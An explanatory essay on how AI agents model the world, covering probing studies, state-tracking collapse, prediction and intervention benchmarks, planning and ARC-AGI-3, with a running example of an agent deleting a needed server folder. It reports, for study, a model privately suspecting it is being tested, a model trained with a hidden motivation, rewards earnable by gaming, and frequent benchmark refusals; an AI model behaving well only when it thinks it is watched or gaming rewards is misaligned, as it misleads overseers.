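The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network. The comparison model received the masses as input, whereas the network had little chance of inferring a planet's mass from positions, because that mass barely affects the planet's orbit. The missing masses can't easily explain the whole failure, since the network received the positions needed to calculate distance, yet three of the five formulas did not involve distance.

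The failure may be avoidable. Vafa, Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a different kind of network, with Newton's laws of motion built in, recovered the law of gravity from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why the forces did not emerge in the original experiment, focusing on inductive biases, the tendencies that determine how a network extrapolates from limited data.

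Vafa, Chang and colleagues found a simpler explanation for similar failures in Othello. They took networks that already predicted legal moves and further trained them to output the whole board. The predicted boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true board. The networks had learned enough of the board to predict legal moves, and tended to treat different boards alike when both allowed the same moves.

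If a developer trains an agent to free disk space and checks only the free space, the agent may learn to distinguish servers only where the difference affects free space. This would be a serious problem on a server where the billing program needs old_exports, because the agent could not tell that server from one where nothing needs it. More training of the same kind would not help, because the agent would never be penalized for confusing the two.

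### Losing track as the task grows

An agent may also start with a correct picture and lose it during a long task. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, tested whether this happens before the agent starts making invalid moves. They built three simulated environments where agents moved objects between rooms and containers, navigated locked doors, or ran software tools that depended on each other's output.

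At each step, the agent's language model chose an action and then updated a written record of the facts. The researchers compared this record with the true state in the simulator. They varied the number of things the agent had to track and the number of conditions its actions depended on.

In the object-moving task, an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded when the state size (the number of rooms, containers and items) was 5 and always failed when it was 20 or more. A finer series of tests placed the drop at around 14, compared with about 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o broke down sooner than the smaller GPT-4o mini, which doesn't fit Song and Cai's conclusion that stronger models break down later.

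They counted the state as lost when average agreement between the record and the truth, over a window of recent steps, fell below half. Near the breaking point, this happened before the first invalid action in 71 to 78 percent of the failed runs they analysed, depending on the environment and model. The median lead was two steps. In nearly all the other runs, both happened at the same step. Agreement averaged 79 to 88 percent three steps before the invalid action, and 37 to 46 percent when it occurred. Someone comparing the record with the truth could therefore have stopped most of these runs before the first invalid action, whereas a score for the final outcome is available only after the run ends.

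However, the study covers only failed runs, so it does not establish how useful such a warning would be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs fail and the warning comes early enough in 75 of them. If it also goes off in 10 percent of the 900 successful runs, the 90 false alarms will outnumber the 75 useful warnings. Estimating the false alarm rate would require data on how often agents lose track of the state and still succeed.

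The evidence for a sudden collapse is also weaker than the evidence about timing. Song and Cai argue that success should decline gradually if small errors simply accumulated, but accumulated errors can also produce a steep drop. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 40 steps without error 67 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for an agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time. The main experiment also doubled the state size from one level to the next, which makes the decline look more abrupt.

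On the server, the warning could come much further ahead of the damage than in the simulator. The simulator rejects invalid actions immediately, but deleting old_exports is a valid command, and nothing fails until the end of the month. If the agent kept a written list of the folders it considered unused, the company could compare it with the server's logs of which programs open which files. The logs would have to go back at least a month to include the billing program.

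### Reading the activity of large models

Written records are useful only if they reflect what the model represents internally. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it more important to read the model's internal activity directly.

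Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate that activity into text. One copy of a language model receives the activity and writes a description of it. A second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. Unlike a probe, this method does not require an evaluator to choose a fact in advance and collect labelled examples.

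The method can reveal parts of a model's picture that an evaluator might not think to ask about, including whether the model thinks its situation is real. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the descriptions suggested 16 percent of the time that the model suspected a test, though it never wrote this down. In real conversations, the figure was below 1 percent. If an agent leaves a folder intact only because it thinks it is being tested, the test result is a poor guide to what it will do on a working server.

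However, the descriptions can be wrong, and they sometimes include details that are not in the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. The problem with powerful probes is also worse here, because the describing model is a full language model that can fill gaps with plausible guesses. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of tokens, or word fragments, for each piece of activity it translates.

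Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motivation and asked automated auditors to find it without access to the training data. The auditors succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with these descriptions, and in less than 3 percent with other tools.

Opinions differ on how much this work can achieve. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in 2026 that about 90 percent of the neuron directions examined in one large model have a single main function, and argued that researchers may be able to understand networks much better than they had feared. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but thinks some of the excitement about it is excessive. Even a complete list of what each neuron does would not show whether an agent's picture of a particular server is correct, because checking that also requires knowing the facts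 about the server.

Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey explains that investigating unwanted behaviour often depends on knowing what was going on inside the model when it acted, and that monitors of internal activity are now more urgently needed. In May 2026, Anthropic still considered its text descriptions of internal activity impractical to use on every token of a long transcript, or for large-scale monitoring during training. If a monitor suggested that the agent was unsure about old_exports, the company using the agent would have good reason to pause the deletion. If the monitor found nothing wrong, the company would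 still need to check which programs use the folder.

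## How well agents predict what their actions will change

An agent can understand the current state correctly and still mispredict what an action will change. Evaluators can test its predictions against what happens, but the results depend heavily on what they ask the agent to predict and how they score the predictions.

### How to score a prediction

The strictest score is exact match, which counts a prediction as correct only if it matches the environment's response exactly. This works for a command that lists the files in a folder, but exact match is too strict when several wordings describe the same result, or when part of the result is arbitrary, such as the process number a server assigns to a new program.

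AgentWorldBench, the benchmark in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, is more lenient. File contents must match exactly, but process numbers and timestamps only have to look valid. A language model compares each prediction with the real response and rates it for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The final score is the average of these five ratings, so a prediction that looks right can score fairly well even if its facts are wrong.

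For probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$\text{Brier}(p, y) = (p - y)^2$$

A lower score is better. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to evaluate language models' predictions of events in a strategy game. One question is whether the player Leonidas will form a new alliance within 120 turns. The model is given the base rate for such questions, which is 26 percent. Suppose a model answers 60 percent.

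| | Model's score (60%) | Base rate's score (26%) | Model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alliance forms** | 0.160 | 0.548 | +0.388 |
| **No alliance** | 0.360 | 0.068 | −0.292 |

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether 60 percent was a good answer. If the true chance is 60 percent, the model gains 0.6 × 0.388 − 0.4 × 0.292, or about 0.116, on average. If the true chance is 26 percent, it loses the same amount on average. The expected score is best when the stated probability equals the true one, so a model can't improve it by exaggerating. Good scores require calibration, meaning that events given a 60 percent chance happen about 60 percent of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that always repeats the base rate may be well calibrated but gains nothing.

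For quantities, evaluators can compare the model's error with that of a simple trend forecast. If a server's free space fell from 60 to 50 gigabytes last week, the trend forecast for next week is 40. Suppose the model predicts 39 and the true figure is 38. The model's error is half that of the trend forecast, so its skill, which is one minus the ratio of the two errors, is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A skill of zero means the model did no better than the trend forecast, and a negative skill means it did worse. The comparison is useful because many quantities change slowly, so a model can predict them accurately without using any information about how the server works.

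### Predicting the next response

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately language models predict the results of an agent's actions in five text environments. Each model read the task history and the agent's next action, then predicted the environment's response and whether the task was complete. A prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched what happened. The study tested seven general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with and without three worked examples. It also trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on tens of thousands of recorded interactions from each environment. The table gives the best general-purpose result in each condition.

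| Environment | No examples | Three examples | Small model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 57% | 73% | 98.6% |
| Text games (TextWorld) | 18% | 49% | 71% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 59% | 66% | 79% |
| Software tools (StableToolBench) | 0% | 0% | 49% |

The table compares different models, so it does not isolate the effect of training. It does show that experience with a particular environment can matter more than general ability. Some of the zeros also reflect how strict exact match is, because a tool's response could be worded in many ways.

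In the household and science environments, where the two scores were near perfect, the world model had the advantage of a full description of the starting state. This description can include facts hidden from the agent, such as the contents of a closed drawer. The world model did not have this advantage in the other environments. On the server, an equivalent description would list every program that reads old_exports, which is the information the agent lacked.

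Newer models still often make wrong predictions when an action has indirect effects. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 prediction tasks in areas including code, business software and games. The researchers executed the actions to get the correct answers, and a prediction passed only if it gave the correct resulting state. GPT-6 Astra passed 49.6 percent of the tasks, and Grok 4.6 came second with 28.1 percent.

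The models' average success rate was 43.5 percent when the action changed nothing and they only had to predict its output. It fell to 5.1 percent when the action also changed something it did not name. Deleting old_exports is an example, because the command names the folder but not the billing program. However, almost all the tasks with indirect effects were long audits that also required the model to remember early events, so the study can't show how much each difficulty contributed to the drop. GPT-6 Astra passed 33.5 percent of the 952 tasks that combined indirect effects with a deciding event more than 40 turns back, while the median for the other models was 2.2 percent.

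The overall ranking also partly reflects refusals, which the benchmark counts as failures. Several Claude models refused many tasks because of safeguards against cyberattacks. Claude Opus 5.5 came third despite refusing 41 percent of the tasks.

The smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model passed 14.5 percent of the tasks in GlobeBench but scored 56 out of 100 on AgentWorldBench, less than three points behind the leader. The tasks differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but partial credit probably explains some of the gap. A company that wants to know whether an agent will notice a broken billing program should prefer a test in which a convincing description of the wrong outcome fails.

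### When a plan works only in the model

Errors can build up over a rollout. To measure this, Li, Wang and colleagues let agents attempt tasks inside the trained world model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio is

$$\text{consistency ratio} = \frac{\text{success rate of replayed actions}}{\text{agent's success rate when working directly in the real environment}}$$

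A ratio of 1 means that agents lost nothing by working in the model. The average across seven agents was 0.96 for household tasks, 0.92 for text games, 0.91 for science experiments and 0.67 for online shopping. The shopping model was poor at generating realistic search results. Starting the simulation from real search results raised GPT-4o's ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1, so a few real observations can prevent much of the drift.

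An agent can have a high ratio even when its plans are poor. GPT-4o mini had a ratio of 1.00 on household tasks because it succeeded 7.7 percent of the time in both conditions. The ratio also doesn't show how often plans that work in the world model fail when replayed. In the text games, GPT-4o mini succeeded at every task inside the world model, but its replayed actions succeeded only 69 percent of the time. Someone who approved its plans because they worked in simulation would also have approved the 31 percent that failed.

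Predictions were often worse for agents that behaved unlike GPT-4o, whose interactions were used as training data. In a smaller experiment with science tasks, GPT-4o mini's ratio was 0.49 when the world model was trained only on GPT-4o's interactions, and 0.81 when it was trained on interactions from four agents. Narrow training data left similar gaps in the Othello and street-map models.

Li, Wang and colleagues also had agents check the final purchase in the shopping environment by simulating it first, since they could not undo it. All seven agents succeeded more often, but more checking did not always help. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 18 to 33 percent with up to two checks, but only to 26 percent with up to 50.

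### Predictions in an agent's own reasoning

In the tests described so far, models make predictions when prompted. An agent may also make predictions unprompted while it works, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* tests these. The researchers trained a language model to predict how environments respond to actions, without any tool use in the training. They then ran it as an agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and picked out the turns in which its reasoning contained an explicit prediction. A prediction counted as correct if its meaning agreed with the environment's next response.

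After the training, accuracy rose from 69.9 to 78.3 percent, and the share of Terminal-Bench tasks that the agent completed rose from 33.3 to 39.6 percent.

One task involved setting up a mailing list on a mail server, which kept rejecting messages to the list because the address was not among its known recipients. The server checks the recipient first and then chooses a route. Before the training, the agent assumed the reverse order, predicted that a new routing rule would solve the problem, and tried one routing change after another until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that a routing rule alone would fail, added the address to the known recipients, and completed the task.

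The researchers conclude that the agent improved because it got better at predicting before acting. The example fits that explanation, but the accuracy figures do not establish it. The two versions took different actions and made predictions at different moments, so the later version may have had easier predictions to make. Predicting that a folder listing will contain files is much easier than predicting the order of a mail server's checks, but both count equally toward accuracy. Training could also have improved the agent's general knowledge of software, which would help it both predict and act.

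The method is the useful part for the company. Collecting predictions from an agent's reasoning takes no extra work, and the next response often shows whether they were right, unless the effects are delayed, as with old_exports.

### Why forecasting is easier than predicting an intervention

An agent can often forecast what will happen from past patterns alone. If the billing program has run successfully at the end of each of the last 24 months, an agent can predict that it will do so again without knowing which files it reads. To infer that the program reads the old_exports folder, the agent needs evidence that distinguishes this folder from others. To predict what deleting the folder would do, the agent also needs to know how the program reacts to missing files. The 24 successful runs provide no direct evidence about this, because the folder was there every time.

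*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that even unlimited records of an agent's behaviour can be insufficient to tell whether a bad result came from its world model or from how it makes decisions, because the answer may depend on actions the agent never tried. In such cases, an evaluator has to intervene, for example by deleting the folder on a copy of the server.

Agents can also learn by intervening, provided they explore well. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure called WorldTest to measure how well they do this. An agent first explores an environment with no goal or reward, and can reset it at any time. It then faces a related challenge that it did not see while exploring. AutumnBench applies the procedure to 43 small grid worlds, each with three challenges: choosing what belongs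 in a hidden part of the picture, noticing when a rule of the world changes, and bringing part of the grid into a given arrangement.

The researchers tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better on all three types of challenge, but the comparison favours them. About 20 people tried each problem, and the human score is the 80th percentile of their results, whereas each model had one attempt. On a challenge scored as right or wrong, the human score is full marks even if only 5 of the 20 people solve it. There appear to be no published results for newer models, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how current models compare with people.

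People and models also explored differently. Resets made up about an eighth of people's distinct actions, and people tended to repeat similar actions before and after a reset, as an experimenter reruns a procedure. The models reset far less often, and Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. The models also often kept the rules they had inferred when later observations contradicted them. Warrier and colleagues suspect that poor experiments and failure to revise these rules explain much of the gap in scores between people and models, but they did not test whether more resets would have improved the models' scores.

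### Three kinds of question in one game

CivWorldBench uses one setting to compare how well language models forecast, infer hidden facts and predict the effects of interventions. Li, Yu and colleagues built it on Freeciv, an open-source game in which civilizations expand, trade, form alliances and fight. They generated 475 worlds, each with 3 to 10 computer-controlled civilizations, and chose four decision points in each, for a total of 1,900. At each point, a language model reads three reports on the game, spaced 20 or 40 turns apart, and a summary of the events between them. The game engine records the whole state, including facts that the reports leave out.

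The forecasting questions cover 11 quantities, such as population and number of cities, as well as events such as the capture of a city. For each quantity, the model gives five values that mark a range of likely outcomes. For the questions about hidden facts, the model ranks the civilizations by traits such as aggression and classifies world settings such as the frequency of disasters.

For the intervention questions, the researchers edit a saved game, perhaps by destroying cities or giving a civilization a new technology. They then run the edited game alongside an unedited copy and treat the difference between them as the real effect. The model forecasts the same quantities with and without the edit, and the difference between its two forecasts is its predicted effect. If d is the real effect and d̂ the predicted one, the score for size is

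$$1 - \frac{\sum |\hat{d} - d|}{\sum |d|}$$

If an edit gives a civilization 10 extra military units, a prediction of 6 scores 0.6 and a prediction of no effect scores 0. A prediction of 25 has the right direction but scores −0.5, because any prediction of more than double the real effect scores below zero.

The researchers tested eleven models. The table covers the four that best illustrate the pattern, when the reports describe every civilization.

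| | Skill on quantities | Traits | World settings | Direction of effect | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple reference** | 0 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 0 |
| **GLM-5.3** | 0.37 | 50% | 44% | 57% | −0.25 |
| **Kimi K3** | 0.34 | 50% | 43% | 61% | −0.35 |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 0.33 | 54% | 48% | 65% | −0.08 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0.27 | 56% | 50% | 63% | −0.60 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol with manual and tools** | 0.37 | 56% | 70% | 76% | 0.13 |

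GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at forecasting quantities but did no better than chance on traits. GPT-5.6 Sol was the best at ranking traits but forecast quantities less accurately. Across all eleven, an index of general capability had a rank correlation of 0.84 with skill on quantities, but only 0.07 with skill on traits and 0.15 with skill on world settings. A company therefore can't assume that an agent that forecasts well or is generally capable will also be good at inferring hidden facts.

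The low scores on traits are partly due to limited evidence. A statistical method with much more detailed records of behaviour ranked only 59 percent of pairs correctly, so 56 percent is close to the best that could be expected. By contrast, a comparable method identified the world settings 93 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 50 to 70 percent when it had a manual of the game's rules and regularities, a programming tool and more opportunity to work through the questions. The reports were the same in both cases, so they contained clues that the model had not used without this help.

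### The right direction but the wrong size

Ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of effects better than chance. The exception, Nemotron 3 Ultra, gave unusable answers to at least a third of the intervention questions, and these counted as wrong. All eleven scored below zero on predicting the size of effects. The researchers repeated the test with reports limited to what one civilization could see, and again in worlds with different rules. Across the 33 combinations of model and condition, the only size score above zero was 0.01, for Claude Opus 5 with limited reports.

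Randomness in the game makes the real effects noisy, because an edit can change the sequence of random events that follows. This limits how high a model can score, but it does not explain the negative scores, since a model could have scored zero by predicting no effect.

The researchers also made placebo edits, which resembled the real ones but should have had little effect. For example, a real edit might raise a civilization's aggression setting by 90 points, while the placebo would raise it by 3. Most models changed their forecasts almost as much for a placebo as for a real edit. Li, Yu and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to being told about an edit.

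Inconsistency is another possible explanation. The models usually answered with and without the edit in separate prompts, and the open-weight models ran with settings that make their answers vary. The scoring would count this variation as a predicted effect of the edit. GPT-5.6 Sol with the manual and tools could coordinate its answers, and its forecasts hardly changed for placebos. Asking each model the unedited question twice and measuring how much its answer changes could help distinguish overreaction from inconsistency.

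The company could use the same check before trusting an agent's warnings. It could ask the agent how deleting old_exports would affect the month's billing, ask the same about an empty folder, and repeat each question several times. If the forecasts for the empty folder are just as alarming, the warning about old_exports carries little information, even if it turns out to be right.

### Checking intermediate predictions as well as the answer

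An agent can predict an outcome correctly but be wrong about the events leading up to it. For example, it might correctly predict that billing will fail on the last day of the month, but wrongly expect the program to fail every day until then. Li, Yu and colleagues tested how often this happens.

Four models answered questions at 190 of the decision points, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered them at 30. The models used three formats. In the first, they reasoned however they liked. In the second, they filled in a table of predictions for about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way to the final date before giving their final answer. In the third, they wrote a program that simulated the game, and the researchers ran it 50 times to get the intermediate and final predictions.

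Depending on the model and format, 4.7 to 9.5 percent of the matched predictions beat the simple trend forecast on the final answer but not on the intermediate states. An evaluator who checked only the final answers would have missed the weak intermediate forecasts in these cases.

These percentages are shares of all matched predictions, including those with poor final answers. If half of the final answers beat the trend, about 9 to 19 percent of those answers had weak intermediate predictions. A weak intermediate prediction can still be fairly accurate, because a trend forecast is harder to beat at the quarter mark, when less has had time to change. Some mismatches will also occur by chance.

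The study supports checking intermediate predictions when an agent supplies them, but it does not show that those predictions reveal how an agent normally thinks. In the simulation format, the intermediate states produce the final answer. In the table format, however, a model could fill in the table because the instructions require it and reach its answer some other way. When the models reasoned freely, there were no prescribed intermediate predictions to score.

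Models with better intermediate predictions tended to predict the size of interventions' effects better, with a correlation of 0.69. With only five models, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.15 to 1.00, so the data are compatible with no relationship. Writing a simulator improved GPT-5.6 Sol's effect-size score from −0.53 to −0.24 on its 30 decision points. The other four models did worse with a simulator than with free reasoning. All of these scores are below what a model would get by predicting no effect.

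A game suits this research because its engine records every hidden fact and can replay the same moment with one change. The company could do something similar with copies of a server. It is unclear how well scores in the game predict performance outside it. Li, Yu and colleagues report that the overall benchmark score correlates strongly with results on real-world forecasting leaderboards (0.79 to 0.95), but each comparison covers only four to six models. They also found that, for the same models, the general capability index was a better predictor than the benchmark on three of the four leaderboards. The correlation may therefore reflect general capability more than anything specific to the benchmark. Because the leaderboards measure forecasting, the correlation also offers little evidence that the intervention results apply outside the game.

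### Whether the predictions improved play

Li, Yu and colleagues also tested whether forecasts and advice from two models help an agent play the game. Over 150 turns in 76 worlds, the same agent scored an average of 157 alone, 164 with help from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and 161 with help from Kimi K3. Both differences are small compared with the variation between worlds, and their intervals include zero.

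In a shorter test in 36 worlds, four models each advised the agent on a single plan, and the researchers compared the results with those of plans the agent had reviewed by itself. On average, advice from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 raised the score by 1.4 and 1.3 points, while advice from Kimi K3, the best forecaster of the four, lowered it by 0.7. The intervals again include zero for every adviser, so this is only weak evidence that advice depends on more than forecasting skill. Zhu, Chen and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small prediction error can reverse the ranking of two actions, so even an accurate model can mislead when two options are close.

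In one case, advice helped an agent that had decided to abandon two cities because it took a forecast to mean they were certain to fall. Claude Opus 5 pointed out that the figure was the chance of losing a city if the enemy attacked, and didn't account for how likely an attack was. It recommended spending the remaining gold on a single well-placed defender, and both cities survived. The researchers picked this case afterwards because the advice had worked, so it isn't evidence that advice typically helps.

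Having more plans to choose from brought the clearest benefit. The researchers ran every plan several times, used some of the runs to pick the best plan and scored it on the others. Adding the four advised plans to the original and self-reviewed ones improved the result by 2.4 points, with an interval of 0.8 to 4.2. When the researchers chose plans using only the advisers' forecasts, none of the four produced a clear gain. The company might get more from asking an agent for several ways to free 40 gigabytes and testing them on a copy of the server than from asking it to predict which one is safe.

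## How predictions become plans, and when better prediction helps

To free 40 gigabytes, the agent on the server could delete old_exports, compress the log files or move some folders to a second disk. It has to predict the result of each option and compare the results. A more accurate prediction helps only if it leads to a better choice, which happens less often than one might expect.

### The planning loop

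In a full planning loop, an agent proposes several actions, predicts the result of each, scores the predicted states against its goal and carries out the best action. It then compares the real result with its prediction and plans again from the new state. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) expresses the choice as a maximization over sequences of actions, which in simplified form is

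$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{T-1}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma_k\, r(\hat{s}_k, g) + \gamma_T\, V(\hat{s}_T)\right]$$

Here ŝ is a predicted state, r measures progress toward the goal g, and the weights γ set how much progress at each step counts. The expectation averages over the possible futures that the world model predicts. V estimates further progress after the last predicted state. An agent that simulates only three commands ahead depends on V to account for what happens to the billing program at the end of the month.

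Each step of the loop can fail separately. If the agent never proposes compressing the log files, accurate predictions about the other options can't make up for that omission. If the agent scores plans only by free space, correctly predicting that billing will fail won't affect its choice. Comparing the result with the prediction catches only errors that show up quickly. After the deletion, the free space matches the forecast, so the agent has no reason to plan again until the invoices fail.

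Some developers build the predictor and the scorer as separate components, which lets an evaluator test each on its own. *Seer* (2026) does this for agents that use tools such as web search to research questions. One model predicts what a tool will return, and another estimates whether the agent would then reach a correct answer. The predictor receives only the tool call, not the task's history, so that different agents can share it. This design would work poorly for the server, because the predictor would predict the same folder listing before and after a deletion.

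### Search with a separate model

DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2019, is the best-known system that searches through a learned model. It learned chess, Go and Atari games without access to the rules. Before each move, it used its model to explore a tree of possible continuations. For this search, the model predicted only the rewards, the value of each position and the moves worth considering, and did not reconstruct the board or the screen. Dreamer, a series of systems by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, uses imagined rollouts from its world model mainly to train a controller, which then acts without searching.

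WebDreamer searches over sequences of clicks on a website, using a language model where MuZero uses a specialized model. Such searches are usually shallow because the number of sequences grows exponentially with depth. With five candidate actions at each step, looking two steps ahead means comparing 25 sequences, and four steps means 625. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models that work in text, describes shallow search as needing little compute but missing later consequences.

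### Planning inside a language model's reasoning

A language model can also carry out the whole loop in its own text. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to write a short forecast before each action. The forecast describes the predicted events, lists keywords for the expected milestones and gives a percentage chance of success.

The researchers first tried teaching this format late in training, using worked examples followed by reinforcement learning. The model learned to write convincing forecasts whose content was often wrong, a failure they call the format-capability gap. They then added an earlier stage of training on many task records, into which they had inserted summaries of what happened later. The model then learned the format and went through reinforcement learning. On search and mathematics tasks, it did better than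 models trained by other methods.

One of the rewards is the outcome I (1 for a correct final answer, 0 otherwise) minus the Brier score of the stated chance of success q:

$$I - (q - I)^2$$

A model that states an 80 percent chance of success receives a reward of 0.96 if it succeeds and −0.64 if it fails. Another reward depends on whether the predicted keywords appear later in the task. An agent can earn part of this reward by announcing what it intends to do and then doing it, which requires no knowledge of the environment. For example, if an agent writes "delete old_exports, then check the disk" and does both, its forecast comes true even though it predicted nothing about billing.

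### Planning that nobody built in

Networks can also learn to plan without any component for prediction or search. The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone. They trained linear probes to read which way the network would later push a box off each square. The probes found whole routes before the network made the moves, and the routes improved with more internal computation. When the researchers altered the represented route, the network tended to follow the new one.

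*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025) traces the mechanism in a similar network. Some units store pieces of a route, and learned filters extend these pieces square by square.

These results show that a network can form a plan and use it without writing anything down. The method would be hard to transfer to a language model working on a server. The Sokoban networks have a grid of units that matches the grid of the puzzle, so the researchers knew which units to examine for each square. A language model has no comparable layout of units for the server's folders and programs.

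### World models written as code

Agents that can program can also write the world model as software, which people can read, run and test. Researchers have tried this on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that writes a Python simulator of each game, checks it against all observations so far, simplifies it and uses it to plan. A follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), tests which of these steps help by comparing four versions of the agent. The first only had to keep a written description of the game. The second added a simulator, the third also added regular prompts to simplify it, and the fourth also added programs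 that replayed all past actions and required the simulator to reproduce every recorded screen exactly. All four could write and run code at any time.

The table gives average scores on the 25 public games. The score, out of 100, combines levels completed with the number of actions used, relative to people playing for the first time.

| Model and reasoning effort | Description only | With simulator | Simulator, simplified | Simulator, simplified and checked |
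|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4, high** | 34 | 34 | 31 | 39 |
| **GPT-5.4, extra high** | 41 | 45 | 53 | 54 |
| **GPT-5.5, high** | 59 | 51 | 58 | 66 |
| **GPT-5.5, extra high** | 73 | 70 | 73 | 75 |

Requiring a simulator did not reliably help, and with GPT-5.5 it lowered the score. The version with checks came first every time, but it used about two to three times as much computation as the version with only a description. Its lead may also come partly from the templates and tools that only it received. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the description-only version scored 96 and the checked-simulator version scored 99, and both completed all 183 levels. Each agent played each game only once, so small differences could be chance.

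Replaying past actions tests a model only on situations that have already occurred. In one game, the checked version with GPT-5.5 scored 86 at high effort but 5 at extra-high effort. Rodionov attributes the low score to tunnel vision in that run. On the server, a simulator in which deleting a folder only frees space would correctly reproduce every past deletion, as long as nobody had yet deleted a folder that a program needed.

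Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. In the spring, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on a private set of games. By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98 percent.

These scores depend heavily on the test setup. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while an adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with the adapted one. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with an adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

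GPT-6 Astra's notes contained a compact symbolic model of each game, covering where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote programs to simulate and search the games. One of these, for a maze with moving guards, compared predictions with observations. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have a limited set of rules, unlike the real world. A server is also largely deterministic, but an agent that loses the only copy of a folder can't start again as it could in a game.

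### How small errors reverse a choice

Suppose the agent has two ways to free the space before tonight's backup. It can compress the log files and then move them to a second disk. Each step works 90 percent of the time, so the plan works 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time. Or it can clear a download cache, which frees enough space 78 percent of the time. The first plan is more likely to work, by 3 percentage points.

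Suppose the agent's world model is right about the cache but underestimates the success rate of each of the other two steps by 3 percentage points. The model predicts that compressing and moving will work 0.87 × 0.87 = 76 percent of the time, so the agent clears the cache. If the model had underestimated only one of the steps, it would have predicted 0.87 × 0.9 = 78.3 percent, and the agent would have chosen correctly.

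A less accurate model could have led to the better choice. A model that underestimated both plans by 10 points would predict 71 and 68 percent, and the agent would compress and move the files. That model's average error would be 10 points, compared with less than 3 for the model that led the agent to clear the cache. Errors that affect all the options equally don't change the choice, but a small error about one option can reverse it.

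If an agent chooses the plan with the highest estimated value, and every estimate is within ε of the true value, the chosen plan is at most 2ε worse than the best one. The loss reaches 2ε when the model underestimates the best plan by ε and overestimates the chosen plan by ε. This bound depends on the largest error among the plans compared, so a low average error does not guarantee it.

The average is especially misleading because a planner favors plans that the model overestimates. If it compares 100 equally good plans, it will pick the one that the model overestimates most. Searching through more plans gives the planner more chances to find such a mistake, as when Ha and Schmidhuber's controller learned to exploit errors in its simulated game.

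### Objective mismatch

Developers usually train a world model to predict the next state accurately on average, then use it to choose actions. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert et al., 2020) named the resulting problem and found that a model's prediction score was often a poor guide to how well an agent performed when planning with it. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the researchers could alter a model so that the agent did much worse while the model's prediction score stayed high. Most recorded states had little bearing on whether the pole stayed up, so errors in the few that did could have little effect on the average.

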